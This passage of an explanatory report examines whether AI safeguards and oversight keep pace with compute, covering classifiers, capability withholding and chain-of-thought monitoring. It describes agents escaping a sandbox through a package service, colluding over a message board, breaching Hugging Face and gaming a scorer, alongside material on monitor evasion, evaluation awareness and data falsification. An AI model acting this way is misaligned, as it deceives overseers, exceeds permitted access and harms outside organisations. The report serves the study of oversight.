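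Most of the compute savings came from running the larger classifier less often. In the final system, a linear probe scores all traffic. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes while writing, so it adds almost no compute. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion operations for a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The system sends the 5.5% of traffic that the probe rates most suspicious to the larger classifier, then combines both scores to decide whether to block.

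| System | Compute added, compared with older system | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals per million real requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older system, retested | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 730 |
| Question and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 380 |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 360 |
| Probe first, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 500 |

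If the older system again added 23.7% to inference compute, the newest one would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the systems guarded different models, but the added compute has clearly become small.

The evidence for better protection is weaker. A serious vulnerability means an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. If the newest system had been as weak as the older one, testers would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

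### False positives

If a service receives one million harmless requests a day, a rise of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate means it refuses 3,800 more of them each day, or about 1.4 million a year. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, it refuses 500 a day, or about 180,000 a year. Cunningham and colleagues compare these two rates, but they also retested the older design and found a refusal rate of 0.073%, or 730 requests a day. Using the retested rate, the improvement is 230 requests a day rather than 3,300.

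Even 500 refusals can be a heavy burden if they all fall on the same people. If 1% of the million requests concern chemistry or biology and all 500 false alarms are among them, the service refuses 5% of the harmless questions in those subjects. Harmful requests are also rare. If ten more requests that day are harmful and the classifier catches 95% of them, about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. A developer may accept this when one missed request could help someone make a weapon, but accepting it to prevent minor harms would make little sense.

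Anthropic accepted far more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its hacking classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, leaving a "safety margin" around the harmful ones. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only harmless material. At launch, the company also blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months. In August, the company rewrote the biology rules and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. It still withheld Fable 5's help with virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

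Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1. The drop is partly because the company now allows users to search for software flaws, though not to develop ways to exploit them.

A guard can also become stricter without much gain in safety. The US imposed export controls on Fable 5 in June after Amazon researchers reported getting past its safeguards. Anthropic says that much weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. It still trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts routine coding work more often. If Anthropic's tests are right, the classifier made the model less useful to programmers in order to block something attackers could get elsewhere.

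### Withholding a capability or removing it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. When the classifiers flag a hacking request to Fable 5.1, most interfaces send it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened consistently in Anthropic's hacking tests, so Fable performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8 on them. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 achieved a complete exploit in 222 of 410 attempts on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

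These guards withhold an ability from most users without removing it from the model. Removing it would mean changing the weights so that no prompt could bring it back, for instance by leaving the relevant material out of pretraining. Refusal training also changes the weights, but it may mostly hide abilities. *EvalSafetyGap* reviews evidence that some later training changes a model's refusals more readily than its knowledge, though the evidence covers only selected models and settings.

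Developers can withhold a dangerous ability from the public and still give it to trusted users. Cyberdefenders can use Mythos to find flaws before attackers do, and Anthropic has a similar programme for life scientists. The restrictions are also easy to adjust, as the August update in biology shows. If a guard wrongly flags an ordinary user's request, a weaker model still answers it, so the user loses only the difference between the two models. But the dangerous ability still exists, so one successful jailbreak, stolen copy of the weights or mistaken approval can release it.

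Vetting also excludes people with good reasons for access. In September, eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. To vet customers, a developer needs reliable information about them. In June, the government's order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationalities quickly enough, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

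Fable 5's classifiers also protect Anthropic's commercial advantages. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists model distillation among the requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model. This guard can slow rivals and so may preserve some of Anthropic's lead, even as the other guards reduce what its customers can do.

### Limits on tools and networks

AI agents can run programs and use websites, so developers also restrict what they can reach. One way is to use a sandbox, an isolated computer where an agent can run commands and see the results but can't use the internet or touch other systems. This makes the agent less useful, since much real work involves looking things up or installing software. Developers therefore allow exceptions, any of which might give the agent a way out of the sandbox.

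In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out through such an exception during ExploitGym, a hacking test that asks them to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents had no internet access but could reach an internal service for installing software packages. They exploited flaws in the service to get online and also used it as a message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

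Later findings changed the account in early reports, such as one by Fortune (2026), that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, writes in a post of the same title that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. OpenAI says that its scorer never made the check the agents were trying to pass, so the extra days of hacking did not raise their scores.

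### What OpenAI blames on the models and on the setup

OpenAI attributes the models' part in the incident to their tendencies to cheat for a high score, keep going when a task seemed impossible, communicate without permission, and adopt goals from one another. Complex cheating had become more common during training, which then rewarded it. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some agents recognised that they were doing something unauthorised and refused to take part. Others had doubts but continued when another agent told them to go ahead.

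The setup was also at fault. OpenAI had not applied the guards that protect its public products, and the monitors that read a model's reasoning were not running on these tests. The package service had previously unknown flaws. Staff had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not understand how serious the problem was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such warning signs.

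After the incident, OpenAI found that the system prompt and software used for ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. It also says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These claims are plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident, so they are weaker evidence of whether it would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

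A hundredfold reduction may also be too little when many agents work at once. If the extra guards cut the chance that an agent compromises infrastructure from one in ten to one in a thousand, there is still a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 agents acting independently will do so. In July, a single agent that found a way out could share it with all the others.

OpenAI says that agents using very large amounts of reasoning drove the incident, and that some tried riskier strategies the longer they worked. A tighter limit on reasoning might have helped, but the message board let the agents combine work from separate runs, so a limit on each agent would not have capped what they could do together.

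At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Because the tests were set up incorrectly, these cases may reveal less about the models' tendencies than the OpenAI incident, in which agents worked around controls that were in place. In its system card for version 5.1, Anthropic says that incidents disclosed in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, and that it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 use a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated low in severity.

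The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. OpenAI paused some training after its own incident and now rewards models for stopping when a task is broken or impossible. That could reduce the pressure to cheat, but a model might also learn to give up on hard tasks it could have solved. OpenAI has not published figures on whether or how often this happens.

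### When anyone can download the weights

Classifiers, sandboxes and customer checks run on the developer's computers. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without them, so the only guards that come with it are those in its weights, such as refusal training.

Further training can weaken these too, even when nobody intends it. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, reasoning training alone raised the share of harmful answers from 17% to 60%. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models by researchers at Huawei, also finds that later training and distillation may systematically weaken safety. Users can also deliberately train a model to stop refusing. The Huawei team ranked OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models among the three safest it tested, but that ranking doesn't cover versions that users modify.

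The distinction between withholding an ability and removing it therefore matters most for open models. If a company released Mythos's weights with excellent refusal training, skilled users might soon recover the model's full hacking ability. Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining would be harder to undo, although a user with the missing data and enough compute could train the model on it. Leaving the material out would also deny the ability to defenders and scientists, whom tiered access is meant to serve.

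Open models also limit how long the guards on a closed model can keep an ability out of reach. In AISI's hacking tests, the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, and OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities behind the July incident soon. Guards on a closed model can give defenders those months to fix their software, but after that attackers may be able to use an open model instead.

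## Whether oversight improves with compute as fast as capability does

Developers keep training models with more compute, so a guard that works on this year's model may fail on next year's unless it improves too. Oversight means checking what an AI system does and correcting it, and people or other AI systems can do the checking. The Bitter Lesson suggests that some forms of oversight will hold up much better than others as compute grows.

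### The Bitter Lesson applied to safety

Hand-written rules, such as a list of forbidden commands, cover only the misbehaviour their writers thought of. More capable models find more ways to reach a goal, so people have to keep adding rules. If such rules can't keep up with capability, as Sutton's argument suggests, guards that stay effective will have to come from learning or search.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how a guard can be too narrow. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents kept to one boundary, not manipulating people into giving them access, but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training in other settings. He considers generalisation, or how a model applies its training to new situations, the fundamental problem of alignment.

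OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a guard that does use search. GPT-Red, an AI attacker, looks for prompts that make a model misbehave, and OpenAI trains the model to resist them. One test used indirect prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%, so failures became about 18 times rarer. Astra also refused at high rates in a separate test of fixed jailbreaks, half of which came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. But if attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 injection attempts would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

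The analogy with Sutton's examples is imperfect because the system a guard restrains also gains from compute, whereas photographs don't get harder to recognise when vision programs improve. A learned guard can therefore get better every year and still fall behind the system it restrains. Some hand-made guards also don't depend on intelligence. A computer with no network connection, for example, can't send data over the internet, however capable the model on it is. Such guards tend to fail where people make exceptions for convenience, such as the package service OpenAI's agents used in July.

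### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly each side improves. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an attacker. (They call the two sides Guard and Houdini.) Each model received separate Elo ratings for the two roles. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and it gives the overseer's chance of winning as

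p = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G is the overseer's rating and H the attacker's. With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time, and with a rating 400 points lower it wins one game in 11.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. They expected ratings in a game to stay flat until models were able to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once models had mastered the game. Ratings in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy followed this pattern.

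| Game | What the overseer has to do | Effect of greater general ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improve, overseers faster |
| Debate | A judge chooses the correct answer after two models argue opposite sides | Judges improve, debaters do not |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a hidden flaw that the attacker put in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster |
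| Wargames | A monitor stops a fictional company's AI from escaping | Overseers improve, attackers hardly change |

In three of the four games, greater ability helped the overseer more than the attacker. The exception is less worrying than it looks because, although stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked, those backdoors were no harder to detect. The Debate result in the table comes from one set of questions and is less general than it appears. Two other sets gave similar results, but on a fourth neither judges nor debaters improved much.

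These comparisons favour oversight if the overseer is as capable as the system it watches, but the models people already trust will usually be weaker than a new frontier model.

### Chains of overseers

One proposed answer is nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Dividing the capability gap into more steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed.

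The simplest case in the model used by Engels and colleagues is one in which both sides gain one rating point in the game for each point of general ability. Suppose the overseer has an advantage of A points over an equally capable attacker. A chain of n steps across a total gap of D points then succeeds with probability

[1/(1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n

For a gap of 800 points, this gives:

| Steps | Overseer beats an equal 50% of the time (A = 0) | 91% of the time (A = 400) | 99% of the time (A = 800) |
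| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 9% | 78% |

A chain of oversight steps helps only if the game favours the overseer. Without that advantage, extra steps add chances to fail. When the overseer beats an equally capable opponent 91% of the time, four steps work much better than one, but the whole chain still fails two times out of three.

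Engels and colleagues used the slopes from their own games to estimate the highest success rate any chain could achieve. They did this for a general gap of 400 points, which is large, since voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of 11. The estimates are 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The estimate for Debate is 51.7%, but a judge who tossed a coin would get 50%. Success rates fall further as the gap grows, although Debate's can't fall much below 50%.

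They also point out that the risk accumulates if developers have to repeat the process. If each new generation of models needed its own chain, and a single failure meant losing control permanently, an 88% success rate per chain would still leave about a 50% chance of failure after five or six generations.

The percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts. Prompts told the models to play the attacker, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. The backdoors were often obvious to people. The calculation for chains also treats the steps as independent, although a fooled overseer might pass on its errors. The large differences between games are more useful as a guide to design. Developers should look for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from ability than the attacker does.

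### Longer reasoning and resistance to attack

A model can also act as its own guard by using inference compute to check whether a request breaks its rules. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* by letting o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, with no special training against attacks. Across a variety of attacks, longer reasoning lowered the attackers' success rate, in many cases to near zero.

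This result fits the Bitter Lesson, since the same general method helped against different attacks without anyone writing a rule for each. But Zaremba and colleagues found important exceptions, including settings where more reasoning did not make the model more reliable. They also developed new attacks specifically for reasoning models.

Later work identified two conditions for this benefit. One is that attackers can't see the reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) confirmed the benefit for smaller open models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, but found that longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust when attackers could read the intermediate steps. This could happen because longer reasoning has more chances to include something harmful. If every 1,000 tokens of reasoning had a 1% chance of containing something harmful,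 10,000 tokens would have a 10% chance and 50,000 tokens a 39% chance. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because some attacks extract it, and a model that uses tools while it reasons can be vulnerable too.

The other condition is that training has already made the model fairly robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that inference compute helps more when an attack resembles something in the model's training data. Models that had learned to resist attacks gained more from longer reasoning than models that had not. Less robust models also benefited when the attack was limited enough to be closer to their training data. So a developer probably can't replace safety training with inference compute. The benefit is also least certain for new kinds of attack, which are the ones a developer would most want it for.

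### Safety scores that follow capability

Safety scores that rise with model size may show that oversight scales, or only that the tests measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on many safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the scores correlated highly with both capability and training compute. Developers could therefore present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety, hence the title. The paper recommends that safety research focus on goals separable from general capability.

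If a problem shrinks whenever models get more capable, developers don't need a special guard against it. But a score that correlates highly with capability doesn't measure the problems that scale leaves unchanged or makes worse, and those are the ones developers need guards against.

More capable models can also recognise tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, across Apollo's tests as a whole, Astra's written reasoning included the possibility that it was in an evaluation in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5. Partly for this reason, and partly because it had only three days for testing, Apollo does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

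### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers can learn more about a model's aims by reading its written reasoning, or chain of thought. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from this reasoning and its actions. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK's AISI and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which calls monitorability a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

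Pachocki explains why monitoring a model's written reasoning seemed likely to scale. Much of a reasoning model's ability comes from that reasoning, so as the ability grows, a monitor has more to read. Developers can also train the model on its results without scoring its reasoning, so it has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from users mainly for this reason, since a company that shows reasoning to customers will be under pressure to train it to look good.

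Changes in training or design can remove the advantage of being able to monitor a model's chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for developers to detect this loss. A language model grades whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. In October 2025, several frontier models did well on both measures. The researchers warn that these grades can't replace tests of models that deliberately evade monitoring.

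Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced a broader set of tests, which fall into three types:

- Researchers change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- They choose a problem with few valid solutions and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- They give the model a task in which they can detect cheating or some other property independently, and check whether the monitor predicts it.

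A monitor's score is the share of positive cases it catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 81%, while one that flags everything scores zero.

### The compute price of monitorability

Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. They also found that a developer can match the performance of a large model that reasons briefly by using a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more inference compute in total.

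On Ruiloba Portilla's figures for science questions, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs a little over four times the inference compute to match the larger model's score. A company with a fixed supply of chips could then serve less than a quarter as many requests, though the exact multiple will vary by task.

The monitor also needs compute. If it is as large as the main model and reads each token once, it roughly doubles the total. A monitor a tenth as large adds about 10%, plus the compute for any reasoning it does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring all of Astra's tool use for customers comes at a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. Classifiers needed much less compute once a small probe did most of the screening, and the same might happen with monitors. But detecting questions about weapons is easier than deciding whether an agent is deliberately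 doing poor work.

A limit on inference compute can therefore make a system less safe. A tight token budget discourages long reasoning and leaves less compute for monitors, so a developer may cut oversight to save money. Any inference limit meant as a safety measure would have to exempt monitoring and avoid rewarding models for not writing out their reasoning.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability fell when OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Using the tests by Guan and colleagues, OpenAI found that monitors given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the drop occurred because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in two of the test environments. Monitors given only the model's actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but those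 given everything generally did worse.

Tests by AISI suggest that the length of task Astra can handle without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Astra also has more control over the reasoning it does write. When asked in a test to reason in a particular style, such as only lowercase letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases with roughly 1,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When instructed to evade monitoring in other tests, Astra sometimes succeeded, though apparently not on tasks that required long reasoning.

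Pachocki blames three developments for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, some of which developers have to supervise. They have become better at thinking about and manipulating their own reasoning. And better pretraining makes them smarter without any written reasoning. The third matters most for the relation between compute and oversight, because compute used for written reasoning also produces evidence for a monitor, while compute that improves pretraining can let the model skip that reasoning.

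New designs could add more hidden computation. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation for each token they write. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the method until no one can follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly sure that the new architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested another unusual design, a model that drafts whole blocks of text at once, and found it about as easy to monitor as an ordinary Gemma model. This may be because it still wrote the blocks one after another.

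OpenAI released Astra because other tests suggested it was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but Astra is also harder to monitor, which makes it harder to tell whether it misbehaved less or was caught less often. Highly destructive actions should still be visible without the chain of thought. OpenAI is much less confident about catching a model that deliberately underperforms, because its actions look like honest mistakes.

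### AI systems that do alignment research

If people can't improve guards quickly enough, AI systems might do it. Anthropic began with narrow research problems. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026), agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a version of the problem that chains of overseers are meant to solve. Anthropic reports that the agents outperformed human researchers.

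In August, Anthropic gave its automated researchers ten alignment failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents proposed ways to train the model further, tested them and used the results to improve their methods. A fix had to raise the safety score without reducing the model's capabilities. Anthropic then checked the best methods on safety tests the agents had not seen, on larger models, and with Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations with a hostile user.

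According to Anthropic, the agents found working fixes for all ten failures. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while experienced human researchers' ideas closed 20%. A model that started at 60% would reach 94% instead of 68%. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. If those models followed the corrected Chinchilla formula, the largest would need about 20 times the training compute, or nearly two years of growth at the recent rate.

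This is the best evidence so far that compute can improve guards directly, since the agents could run more experiments with more compute. But someone had already identified each of the ten failures and built a test for it. The agents then optimised against those tests, which risks over-optimisation, although the unseen tests and Petri provide some protection. A larger model also does not necessarily know how to hide its behaviour.

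Finding unknown failures may be harder than fixing known ones. After Anthropic's models breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, the company admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. An automated researcher could have trained models against such a test, but only after someone recognised the need for it.

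The automated researchers also need oversight. In another Anthropic study, teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. If large teams do most of the safety research, anyone checking their work who is weaker than the researchers faces the same disadvantage as the overseers in the four games.

### Can safety research keep up?

In his November essay for OpenAI, Pachocki doubted that alignment research could match a sudden acceleration in pretraining research, even with help from AI. Pretraining researchers have a clear number to reduce, and an AI system can test its proposed methods against it, but alignment researchers have no equivalent measure. Pachocki wrote in September that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others, so automated research will probably make more progress on capability than on the problem of hidden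 intentions.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that researchers from AISI's alignment team and the start-up Timaeus founded the nonprofit Sequent because they believe "alignment is not on track". They want methods that give people more confidence that superintelligent systems are safe.

The case for optimism rests partly on Pachocki's account of how safety has improved. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made assistants both more useful and better behaved, and chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only because of progress on reasoning models. Further gains in capability could bring new oversight tools in the same way. He hopes to train monitors that read a network's internal activity as well as its written reasoning. Such monitors would be learned, general and able to use more compute, as the Bitter Lesson recommends, and they might still work when a model produces no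 written reasoning. OpenAI has not yet shown that they can make up for the monitoring lost to Astra's shorter reasoning.

Automated alignment research has also expanded from single problems to ten failures within a few months. If the agents doing this research improve as quickly as the models behind them, safety research could speed up a lot. But the same agents can do capability research, so they will close the gap only if safety research gets a larger share of the gains. Developers can influence that share. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, lets safety researchers use a new model before it helps to build the next one.

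Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress in general. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not specify that limit when it released Astra.
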